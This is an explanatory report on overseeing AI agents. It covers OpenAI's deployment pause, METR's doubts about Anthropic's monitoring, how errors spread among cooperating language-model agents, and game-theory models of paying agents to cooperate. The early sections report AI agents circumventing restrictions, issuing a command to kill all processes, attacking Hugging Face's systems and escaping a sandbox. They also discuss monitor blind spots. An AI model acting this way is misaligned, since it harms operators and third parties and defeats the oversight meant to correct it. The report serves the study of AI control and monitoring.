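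OpenAI paused the whole internal deployment because of incidents like these. Stopping only the sessions that had misbehaved would have left other copies of the same model running with the same tendencies. If one billing agent has a bad instruction, an overseer can pause just that agent, but if the fault lies in the model that all 100 agents share, the others will probably repeat it, so the overseer should pause them all.

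OpenAI made four changes before restoring limited access. It built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, partly by improving its memory for instructions during long sessions. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue. Finally, it made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

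To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. The original sessions serve as a rough baseline, though OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same action in a replay. The test also used only failures that the company already knew about.

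One of the supposedly minor misses involved a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no damage. The same command might succeed next time, so judging such a miss by its outcome understates its severity.

On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the pause and for publishing the details but objected to the restart. He argues that the safeguards mainly catch attempts to get around restrictions and do little to make the model less inclined to try. He also doubts that forgotten instructions were the real cause, and points out that the company did not explain why the old system caught the incidents only afterwards. OpenAI would presumably reply that limited use reveals failures that no test anticipates. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. That is encouraging,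 but OpenAI would also have reported none if its monitor had serious blind spots.

The pause could not undo what had already spread. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing. What passed from one company's agent to another's was a useful discovery, but a leaked password could have spread the same way.

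Later pauses suggest that it is hard to know when to restart. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended some of its training and evaluation and strengthened its security. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training again in September because agents had escaped a sandbox despite the upgrades. Anthropic has restarted in stages, which limits the damage if the fix turns out to be incomplete. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier for them, then resumed most of its training but kept some environments off until people could review them by hand.

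### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In its August risk report, Anthropic rates the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company had called it very low in February. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across many situations. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. If a model were severely misaligned across many situations without Anthropic's knowledge, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would be enough.

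In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They found the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

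The low rating is therefore a poor reason to rely on the monitoring. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, a more capable model could raise it even if the monitor worked exactly as before. Anthropic partly acknowledges this in its report, which lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test the monitor as METR's researcher did at OpenAI. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their doubts about the monitoring deserve weight because they saw evidence the public has not seen, but they did not estimate how much the monitoring misses.

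### When alerts outgrow the reviewers

OpenAI's six or seven moderate alerts a day left its reviewers plenty of time, but that can change quickly when agents affect one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of such systems.

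A hypothetical reviewer can clear three alerts an hour. An error starts in one agent, and every affected agent passes it to two others each hour. Each newly affected agent raises one alert, so the first four hours bring 1, 2, 6 and 18 alerts. The reviewer keeps up for two hours, but is three alerts behind after the third and 18 behind after the fourth, which is six hours of work. A second reviewer who works just as fast would double the capacity but delay the start of the backlog by only an hour, because by then the number of new alerts is tripling every hour.

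If agents keep working while their alerts wait, the error keeps spreading. Under a rule like OpenAI's, they pause when nobody clears the alert in time. A reviewer who needs 20 minutes per alert can clear only one of several simultaneous alerts within half an hour, so most of the flagged agents stop and the error spreads more slowly. Pausing also means lost work, including the work of agents flagged by mistake. For the billing agents, losing that work is usually better than letting the error spread, as long as a paused agent does not hold a file that the others need.

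An overseer can impose such a rule only on agents they control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations' agents interact. If the billing agents exchange invoices with a supplier's agents, pausing all 100 billing agents does not stop the supplier's agents from acting on invoices that are a hundred times too high.

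## Errors that pass between cooperating language-model agents

If each affected agent passes an error to two others every hour, there are soon more alerts than any reviewer can clear. Many errors never spread that far, and some stop at the agent that made them, but others end up in the group's finished work. To learn what determines how far an error spreads, researchers plant a known error in a small group of language-model agents and follow it from message to message.

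### How one agent's mistake becomes another's premise

A language-model agent works from its *context*, the text in front of it, which mixes instructions, documents and other agents' messages. Another agent's guess can look the same there as a checked fact. An agent that reads the note about dollars writes code that is correct only if the note is true, and the next agent may take that code as confirmation of the note. But twelve agents that copied the note provide no more evidence than the note alone. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how early errors enter memory as assumptions and later reappear as apparent corroboration.

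Wang and colleagues traced the causes of 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error and its first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. An overseer who repairs the work where the symptom appears is therefore likely to leave the original error uncorrected.

Agents may follow another agent even when they have evidence that it is wrong. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task, the evidence needed to solve it and another agent's draft answer, then compared the results with and without the draft. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the draft turned 11% of otherwise correct answers into wrong ones. The rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. The researchers examined 82 cases closely, and in 77 of them the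 model had adopted the draft's wrong answer rather than making a different mistake.

In one case, a model had to say which of two film directors was from the United States. The evidence said that Wayne Wang was born in Hong Kong and W. D. Richter in Connecticut. The model remarked that its colleague had "oddly" picked Wang, then gave the same answer "for consistency". Instructions to put the evidence first barely helped. In one test, a model abandoned 16 of 64 correct answers with such an instruction and 17 without it.

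### A model of how errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted a model of epidemics to follow one false statement through a group. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the statement in round *t*. (An agent that mentions the statement only to reject it does not count.) In each round, an agent in error passes the statement along any one link with probability β, and drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. Then

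*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that keep the error and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. For example, if β is 0.3 and an agent reads two colleagues who are both wrong, it escapes both with probability 0.7 × 0.7, so it has a 51% chance of adopting the error.

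While the error is still rare, it grows if

βρ > δ,

where ρ is the *spectral radius* of the communication graph. To see what this number measures, imagine that one agent sends a message to all its readers, that each of them forwards every copy to all of its own readers, and so on. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of copies grows per round in the long run. Suppose a hub exchanges messages with four workers. One copy at the hub becomes four, one at each worker. The workers send these back, which puts four copies at the hub, and the next round makes 16. The number quadruples every two rounds, so it doubles per round on average, and ρ is 2. If all five agents exchanged messages with one another, each copy would become four in every round, and ρ would be 4.

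If β is 0.3 and δ is 0.4 for the hub with four workers, then βρ is 0.6, which exceeds δ, so a rare error grows by a factor of 1 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 per round. Halving β to 0.15 lowers the factor to 0.9, and the error dies out. Isolating the hub removes every link, so only correction remains and the factor is 0.6. The table shows the course of an error that starts at the hub, calculated with the full formula.

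| Average number of the five agents in error | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| β = 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Hub isolated from the start | 0.6 | 0.1 | under 0.01 |

In the first row, the number of agents with the error settles at about 1.25 and never reaches zero, because agents that have dropped the error pick it up again from others. In the second row, the error still spreads for one round before it declines, because the hub reaches all four workers at once, so keeping βρ below δ doesn't protect the agents that read the hub's output first.

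An overseer could lower β by having workers check some of the hub's claims against the original documents. Isolating the hub is quicker but stops the work that depends on it, and may not be enough if the workers read one another's output. For example, cutting off one of five fully connected agents leaves four with a spectral radius of 3, and βρ is still 0.9.

### Where the threshold misleads

A correction rate (δ) of 0.4 is probably too high. Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents and estimated δ at between 0 and 0.025. The "error" in those runs was a random codeword, which gave the agents nothing to correct, but runs with false claims also gave rates of only 0 to 0.10. If δ is zero, an error will spread through a group whose messages circulate, however small β is, and halving β only slows the spread.

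Slowing the spread of an error can still be enough if the job ends soon. In one group with a hub, a checking system cut β from 0.42 to 0.07. The fitted δ was zero, so the condition still predicted growth. Yet only 18% of the agents were in error at the end, compared with 80% without the system.

The condition can also wrongly predict that a group is safe. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next and receives nothing back. Messages stop at the last agent, so the spectral radius is zero and βρ can never exceed δ. But in two four-agent chains that Xie and colleagues tested, an average of 89% and 100% of the agents ended up in error. The spectral radius describes growth in groups whose messages circulate, so it doesn't capture how an error can reach every agent in one pass along a chain. An overseer also needs to count the agents downstream of each source. Xie and colleagues call the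 threshold a heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated predictor.

Agents probably correct some kinds of error more often than others. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by single agents that used websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. However, an agent that types a city into the wrong box can see the mistake on the next screen. The billing agents' tests don't reveal their mistake, because the tests rely on the same false note as the code.

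### Errors that start at a hub

Xie and colleagues compared starting points for an error by putting an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. They used two common frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, each with a supervising agent as the hub and three workers.

| Framework | Agents in error when the hub had the notice | Agents in error when a worker had it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
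| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

With three workers, the spread model predicts that an error at the hub will produce about 1.7 times as much early growth as one at a worker, but the measured ratios are 10 and 6. The model assumes that β is the same on every link, but workers probably accept a supervisor's instructions more readily than the supervisor accepts their reports.

The 100% figure also overstates the danger of an ordinary mistake, since agents are supposed to follow their own instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a plain false claim into the agents' messages, it rarely reached the finished product in most settings, but in one it did so in 47% of runs. Claims the researchers disguised to fit the task got through much more often.

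Suppose a hub has 20 workers, an error by the hub affects all of them, and an error by a worker affects two. If every agent is equally likely to make a mistake, reviewing the hub prevents ten times as much damage as reviewing one worker. But the 20 workers together are expected to cause twice as much damage as the hub, so an overseer who reviews only the hub does nothing to prevent two thirds of the expected damage.

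The best-connected agents are not always the best choice when picking further agents to check. In *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Itkin (2026) calculated where to put eight correcting agents in a network of three tightly connected groups of five. A mathematical stand-in for the remaining error was 9.1 without correctors. It fell to 2.3 when correctors were added one at a time, each where it helped most, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most links. Well-connected agents often share neighbours, so a corrector beside another corrector adds little.

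A company can also measure how its own agents respond to errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each task with and without a planted error, estimated how strongly each agent passed the error on, and combined the estimates along the workflow. The predicted ranking of the systems by overall sensitivity to errors had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The researchers then gave extra evidence to the agent that scored as weakest on a related measure. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, and the agents processed 16% more text. The comparison was with systems given no extra evidence, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent.

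### What late correction costs

Xie and colleagues also varied when the intervention happened. They counted *polluted rounds*, the amount of work containing the error that the agents had produced before the intervention. The average was 1.0 for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The researchers present this as evidence of "consensus inertia", a growing resistance to correction.

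The figures don't test that claim, because they count only the error that built up before anyone stepped in and would rise in the same way even if every late correction worked perfectly. To test for resistance, researchers would have to correct the error at each step, then compare how often the finished work was right. The figures do measure the amount to repair. If redoing a polluted round costs $40, waiting from step 2 to step 6 raises the bill from $40 to $156.

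Itkin shows how a delayed correction could make an error worse. Suppose a group's sales forecast has been 10 units too high for several rounds. Each round, a checker subtracts 80% of the error, but it uses figures that are two rounds old. The error goes from 10 to 2, −6, −14 and −15.6 because the checker keeps correcting an error that is already gone. It later swings back to 21.5, and the swings keep growing. If the checker subtracts only 30% each round, the error overshoots slightly and then settles. With a two-round delay, the error in this simple case settles only if the checker subtracts less than about 62%.

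This applies more to quantities that agents adjust up and down, such as forecasts, than to facts such as the unit of a price. The evidence from language models is also limited. Estimates varied more with longer delays in five of six models, but that analysis was exploratory, and the results of a separate study with 400 factual questions were inconclusive about whether delay made errors more or less variable. Still, it takes little effort to check whether one correction has taken effect before sending another, just as the operator of a swarm does better to let the swarm settle first.

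### What a correction should say

Gong and colleagues tested several ways of telling a model that another agent's draft was wrong. The most effective warning identified the wrong answer and the evidence it contradicted. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped less, and a warning that pointed to the wrong place did not help. The researchers knew in advance where the errors were, so the results show how much a correction can help once someone has found the mistake. For the billing agents, "the note on line 12 says dollars, but the old documentation says cents" should work better than "check your units".

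Agents may acknowledge a correction without acting on it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Some groups ignore the correction or adopt it too weakly to change the result, and others make only superficial changes without checking that they fix the underlying error. The overseer should check the corrected work instead of relying on an agent's reply that it has understood.

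Correcting an agent may also be harder than misleading it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small language models answer multiple-choice questions, then answer them again after seeing the answers of six simulated colleagues.

| | Mixed colleagues | Unanimous colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% (all colleagues wrong) |
| Wrong answers that became right | 32.7% | 51.5% (all colleagues right) |

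Harmful changes rose by 47 percentage points when the simulated colleagues were unanimous rather than mixed, while helpful changes rose by only 19. Part of this difference comes from the comparison group. Three of the mixed colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group already favoured the right answer. The gap between 62.9% and 51.5% is much smaller. The questions the models first got wrong were probably also harder, and the simulated colleagues never gave reasons.

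Gong and colleagues' results suggest that a correction with reasons might do better. Asking a model to reconsider is a poor substitute. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, it reduced harmful changes from 64% to 41%, but also helpful ones from 53% to 33%. The models mostly went back to their first answers, whether right or wrong.

### When removing a message helps

The overseer can also delete a suspect message before other agents read it. Deleting a wrong message helps the reader, but deleting a correct one takes away useful information. Let *g* be the accuracy gained by removing a wrong message and *l* the accuracy lost by removing a correct one. If a share *p* of the removed messages are wrong, removal pays when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, which means

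*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Gong and colleagues measured both effects and also tested a language model as an error detector.

| | Writing database queries | Combining facts from several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that were wrong | 61% | 13% |
| Gain from removing a wrong draft | 10.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Loss from removing a correct draft | 20.7 points | 25.4 points |
| Share of flags that must be right to break even | 66% | 94% |
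| Share of the detector's flags that were right | 92% | 35% |

Removing the flagged drafts raised accuracy from 40% to 46% on the database queries and lowered it from 74% to 73% on the other task, though the margins of error are wide. The detector was only slightly worse at telling correct drafts from wrong ones on the other task, where it flagged about 13% of correct drafts, compared with 9% on the database queries. Most of its flags on that task were mistaken because so few of the drafts were wrong.

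The same arithmetic applies to the monitor from the first section, whose alarms were right only 8% of the time. Automatically deleting every message it flagged would almost certainly do more harm than good. Checking each flagged message against its source is more useful.

### Why detection may not contain an error

Xie and colleagues built a system that does this checking between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts these, the system sends it back to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. If the agent keeps repeating the claim, the system leaves it out. It either checks uncertain claims further or passes them on with a warning.

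In tests with planted false claims, 89% to 94% of runs ended with a product free of those claims, depending on how much the system checked. The researchers then switched off parts of the system.

| Version | Runs that ended without the error | Text processed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2.2% | 7,365 |
| Claims checked, but none blocked or sent back | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No screening or verification of claims | 14.4% | 14,708 |

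Checking a claim without blocking it used almost five times as much text as no protection and prevented almost nothing. The claim still reached the other agents, and a warning label does little to stop them from using it. When Gong and colleagues labelled a wrong draft as the output of an unverified tool, one model followed it in 16 of 64 cases, compared with 17 when the label named a teammate.

Blocking too much also fails. When Xie and colleagues replaced whole suspicious messages with a placeholder, the error stayed out of 79% of runs, but only 11% of all runs ended with a product that was both uninfected and usable. Removing the false claim and delivering the rest of the message preserves more of the work. Fully verifying uncertain claims only when they came from hubs kept 93% of runs clean, compared with 94% when all uncertain claims were fully verified, and used about half as much text.

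Xie and colleagues use "rollback" to mean returning a message to its sender before it is delivered. Their experiment therefore supports isolating an error early, but it doesn't show how well an overseer can restore a population that has already built on the error. They also removed blocking and returning together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

If the overseer corrects agents one at a time after an error has spread, those not yet corrected can pass it back to the others. Suppose the overseer has corrected 11 of the 12 billing agents that relied on the note. If the last one passes the error to each of the others with probability 0.3, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them picks it up again in the next round. The overseer should first pause all 12 and correct the shared note, then restore each agent's work to a version from before it read the note and remove the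 false unit from its context. If an agent's later work is worth keeping, the overseer can repair the affected code instead of restoring the earlier version, but should test the repair against the old system before letting other agents read it.

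## Simulated populations: when to pay for cooperation

Errors spread among language-model agents because the agents read one another's work. A behaviour can also spread because it helps an agent score well and the highest scorers are copied. Suppose a company scores its billing agents by the number of tasks they finish, and every night copies the instructions of the highest-scoring agents to the others. An agent that records the source of every claim in the shared notes helps its readers but finishes fewer tasks than one that doesn't. The practice dies out, even though all the agents would finish more tasks if everyone kept it up. The overseer could add points to the scores of agents that record their sources, but would have to decide which agents to reward, how many points to give them and when to stop.

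Researchers in evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when individuals copy whoever is doing well, have worked on this problem for years. Their evidence comes from simulations and proofs about very simple agents, not from people or language models.

### The game, the copying rule and the payment

The usual game is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.8 while the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting never earns less than cooperating against the same opponent, but a pair of cooperators earns more than a pair of defectors.

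The simulation had 10,000 agents on a *lattice*, a square grid whose edges wrap around so that every agent has four neighbours. In each generation, an agent plays all four and adds up its earnings. It then copies the behaviour of its highest-scoring neighbour, unless its own score is higher. In a noisier version, agent A picks a neighbour B at random and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^((*f*_A − *f*_B)/*K*)),

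where *f* is an agent's score and *K* is the amount of noise. With *K* = 0.3, an agent copies a neighbour that scores 1 point more 97% of the time, and an equally successful one half of the time.

Before the copying, an outside decision-maker can add a payment θ to a cooperator's score. The decision-maker can't order anyone to cooperate, and wants widespread cooperation for the lowest total cost. Researchers have compared three kinds of rule:

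- A *population threshold* pays every cooperator as long as cooperators make up no more than a set share of the population.
- A *neighbourhood threshold* pays a cooperator only if no more than a set number of its neighbours cooperate.
- A *connectivity threshold* pays a cooperator only if it has enough links to other agents.

The payment, θ, must be large enough to change which strategy agents copy. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4 × 1.8 = 7.2, while each of its neighbours has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector will copy one of them only if θ is more than 4.2.

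### What it costs to stop too soon

A lattice of 25 agents is small enough to work through by hand. Five defectors form a cross, the other 20 agents cooperate, and the payment is 6.

In the first generation, the decision-maker pays all 20 cooperators, which costs 120. Each arm of the cross earns 5.4 and has a cooperating neighbour that now scores 9, so all four arms switch to cooperation. The defector in the centre earns nothing but keeps defecting because it had no cooperating neighbour to copy. There are now 24 cooperators, or 96% of the population.

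With a population threshold of 90%, payment stops at this point. The last defector earns 7.2 from its four neighbours, which earn 3 each, so all four copy it and the cross returns. With a threshold of 100%, the decision-maker pays the 24 cooperators another 144 in total. The last defector's neighbours then score 9 each, so it copies them.

| Generation | Paid with a 90% threshold | Paid with a 100% threshold | Paid only to cooperators next to a defector |
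|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 48 |
| 2 | 0 | 144 | 24 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 360 | 264 | 72 |

The lower threshold is cheaper for the first four generations and more expensive from the fifth onwards. After 200 generations it has cost 12,000, and defectors remain. The neighbourhood rule in the last column eliminates them at a cost of 72, because it pays nothing to cooperators that have no defector to copy.

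### Results in evenly connected populations

Han and colleagues found the same pattern among 10,000 agents. The population rule led to cycles unless its threshold was high, and it produced a high level of cooperation only when the threshold was above 85%. Paying cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour worked as well as paying all cooperators and cost far less. In a typical run with noisy copying and a payment of 3, it cost 220,000, compared with 2.1 million for paying every cooperator. As cooperation spreads, paying every cooperator becomes more expensive, but the neighbourhood rule becomes cheaper because fewer cooperators have defecting neighbours. A stricter rule, which paid only cooperators with at least two defecting neighbours, left a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, so the decision-maker had to keep paying in every generation.

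Without noise, the neighbourhood rule needs a payment of at least 5.2, rather than just over 4.2. Suppose two defectors sit diagonally next to each other and share two cooperating neighbours. Each shared cooperator earns only 2, so a payment of 5 raises its score to 7, below the defectors' 7.2. If the decision-maker pays everyone, each shared cooperator also has a cooperating neighbour that scores 9, so it keeps cooperating. Under the neighbourhood rule, that neighbour receives no payment and scores 4, so the shared cooperator defects. Paying everyone is therefore the better policy for payments between 4.2 and 5.2.

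When the decision-maker could see every agent's score and pay just enough to beat the best defector nearby, the total cost was only slightly lower than with the simple neighbourhood rule.

In a *well-mixed* population, every agent plays every other, so there are no neighbourhoods to look at. Han and Tran-Thanh (2018), in *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, studied one with 100 agents, noisy copying and a slightly different set of earnings. If the decision-maker pays θ to each cooperator whenever there are at most *t* of them, the population cooperates 99% of the time in the long run as long as

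*t* × θ ≥ 147.

A payment of 5 therefore needs a threshold of 30 cooperators, and a payment of 40 needs a threshold of 4. A payment of 1 can't reach even 50% cooperation, which requires a product of 101.

The lowest threshold that reaches the target can cost more than a higher one, because defectors can return if payment stops early and the decision-maker then has to pay for the same progress again. Han and Tran-Thanh found that cooperators could maintain their numbers without help once they made up about 90% of the population, so paying beyond that point was wasteful. This was true only when scores had a fairly weak influence on copying. When the influence was strong, the cheapest policy was to keep paying until everyone cooperated.

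In *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, Duong and Han (2021) analysed a decision-maker who pays for cooperation however many agents already cooperate. They proved that when scores only weakly influence which agents are copied, the smallest payment that reaches the target also has the lowest total cost. When that influence exceeds a critical strength, total cost no longer rises steadily with the payment, so a larger payment can cost less overall.

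### Why payments can backfire on uneven networks

Links are spread less evenly in most communication graphs than in a lattice. *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019) simulated 5,000 agents on *scale-free* networks, where most agents have few links and a few hubs have very many. It compared networks with low and high *clustering*, which is how often an agent's neighbours are linked to each other.

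On the networks with little clustering, some payments produced less cooperation than no payment, across a wide range of population thresholds. In one example, a payment of 5 with a threshold of 80% set off long cycles. Very small payments helped slightly at low cost, and very large ones helped more at high cost. Intermediate payments did the harm, because they kept cooperators alive among defectors without making them successful enough to convert anyone.

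Suppose a defecting hub has 30 neighbours and all but one of them have copied it. The hub now earns only 1.8, so it will copy the remaining cooperator if that agent earns 10 from its other neighbours. But if payments of 5 have brought ten of the other neighbours back to cooperation, the hub earns 11 × 1.8 = 19.8 by exploiting all eleven cooperators. That beats the first cooperator's 15 (10 plus the payment), so the hub goes on defecting and its neighbours copy it again. A payment of 20 would raise the first cooperator's score to 30, and the hub would copy it.

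There was also little to gain from paying, because without noise, cooperation does well on scale-free networks even if nobody intervenes. A badly chosen payment can therefore do more harm than good.

Many agents can copy a hub, but on the networks with little clustering, payments to hubs did not reach the surviving defectors, which were mostly around poorly connected agents. A hub can also be expensive to persuade. *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations* (2025) therefore ranks individuals by their influence divided by the cost of changing their behaviour. The best targets may be central or peripheral, depending on the population.

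On clustered networks without noise, a minimal payment to all remaining cooperators was enough to reverse a decline in cooperation. The decision-maker could wait until fewer than half of the agents cooperated and avoid the cost of intervening earlier. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023) later repeated the comparison with noisy copying among 2,000 agents. The most efficient policies still cost at most a tenth as much on clustered networks as on the others. But with noise, payments that were too small often reduced cooperation on clustered networks as well.

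Local information also looks less useful in the 2023 study than in the lattice experiments. With noisy copying, the neighbourhood rule produced the largest gains for the least money when its threshold and payment were well chosen, and the worst losses when they were not. Gathering local information is therefore worthwhile if the decision-maker can also test the size of the payment. Otherwise, it is safer to combine the neighbourhood rule with a connectivity threshold that leaves out the least connected agents. In simulations without noise, this prevented the harm but sometimes reduced the gains.

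The two studies differ on whether connectivity alone is a safe basis for payment. In 2019, Cimpeanu and colleagues reported that small and medium payments could reduce cooperation when the connectivity threshold was low, but in 2023 they wrote that paying by connectivity never led to the exploitation of cooperators. Nearly everyone qualifies for payment when the threshold is low, so the risk is probably the same as with the population rule.

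### A game in which a 25% threshold was cheapest

The best threshold also depends on the behaviour the decision-maker wants. In *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?*, Cimpeanu, Perret and Han (2021) used the *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The 10,000 agents, arranged on a lattice, offered either half of the sum or a tenth, and some refused the lower offer. They copied their neighbours' strategies with some noise and occasionally switched to a random one.

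The cheapest neighbourhood rule always had a threshold of 25%, which pays a fair agent only if at most one of its four neighbours is fair. Fairness spreads in this game once established, so payments are needed for isolated fair agents but wasted in neighbourhoods that are already fair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma on the same kind of lattice, the best threshold was 75%, because even a single defector among cooperators does well enough for others to copy it.

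A population threshold was often cheaper still. The table gives the cheapest version of each rule over 500 generations.

| Chance that an agent switches at random | Share of offers that must be fair | Population rule | Neighbourhood rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 530 | 1,395 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 999 | 1,395 |
| 1% | 90% | 1,747 | 4,352 |
| 1% | 99% | 487,514 | 5,957 |
| 20% | 75% | 358,089 | 150,777 |

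With 1% random switching, raising the target from 90% to 99% made the population rule 279 times as expensive. To meet the higher target under that rule, the decision-maker had to pay 0.1 to almost every agent in every generation, which came to nearly 500,000 for 10,000 agents over 500 generations. The neighbourhood rule could pay just the few fair agents surrounded by unfair ones. Local information therefore saved the most when the target was strict and unfair behaviour kept reappearing. When agents switched at random 20% of the time, neither rule could reach 90%.

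### The cheapest payment and the best one

A decision-maker who minimises cost may not choose the best payment for the population. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, measured *social welfare* as the agents' total earnings, including payments, minus what the decision-maker spends. If a payment is worth exactly as much to the agents as it costs the decision-maker, it cancels out, and welfare depends only on what the agents earn from the game. Spending more can then be worthwhile if it leads to better cooperation.

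On a lattice of 10,000 agents, paying only cooperators with a defecting neighbour cost least when the payment was about 2.6, but welfare was highest when it was about 3.0. Both figures are for runs in which more than 90% of agents cooperated. Without noise, the same rule needs a payment of 5.2, so this comparison probably used noisy copying. The researchers rescaled cost and welfare to run from 0 to 1, so the result doesn't show how much welfare is lost by choosing the lower payment.

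In a well-mixed population, the same payment was best for both aims when payments were worth as much to the recipient as they cost and scores influenced copying strongly enough. The best payments could differ when some of the money was lost before it reached the recipient. If a payment was worth more to the recipient than it cost, welfare rose without limit as payments grew, but this result comes mainly from the assumption and is little guide to good policy. The formula also counts welfare only while cooperators and defectors coexist, so it leaves out what the agents earn once they all cooperate, which is the main reason to pay for cooperation.

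### What the models leave out for an overseer

These models count the cost of paying agents but not of observing them. Cimpeanu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this, and describe the population rule as the one that needs less information. But even that rule pays only cooperators, so someone has to find out who they are. If the lattice runs that cost 220,000 and 2.1 million each lasted 50 generations, checking all 10,000 agents in every generation would take 500,000 checks. At 1 per check, a third of a payment, the totals become 720,000 and 2.6 million. At 15 per check, five times a payment, they become 7.7 million and 9.6 million, and the neighbourhood rule saves only a fifth.

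The second case is more realistic for a human overseer, because reading an agent's work takes much longer than adding points to its score. The choice of whom to reward then matters less than how many agents the overseer has to check. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (2016) uses a different model, in which players give up some of their payoff to observe others. When they have to give up a lot, neither monitoring nor cooperation reaches a high level.

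The decision-maker in these models also never mistakes a defector for a cooperator. Recent work such as *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) still assumes complete information about how many agents cooperate. On the lattice of 25 agents, a mistaken payment of 6 to the last defector would raise its score to 13.2. Its four neighbours would score only 9 even with their payments, so all of them would copy it. Agents may also learn to look as though they qualify for payment. A billing agent that earns points for recording sources could cite documents it never opened, and if its score rises, the nightly copying will spread that habit. The overseer should therefore open some of the cited documents before awarding points.

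Another assumption is that behaviour spreads because agents imitate those that succeed. The billing company meets this assumption only because it copies the instructions of high-scoring agents every night. Language-model agents that only read one another's messages may adopt another agent's answer without knowing whether that agent has done well, as they did in Gong and colleagues' experiments. Adding points to a score would not change the agents' behaviour if no agent sees the score and nobody uses it to choose instructions.

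The overseer usually has powers that these models rule out. The employee with the billing agents can tell all 100 to record their sources, correct the last agent that doesn't, or stop ranking agents by finished tasks alone. Any of these would probably take fewer resources than rewarding agents one at a time. Rewards make more sense when the overseer can't give orders, for example to a supplier's agents, or when agents follow an instruction for a day and then return to their old behavior.

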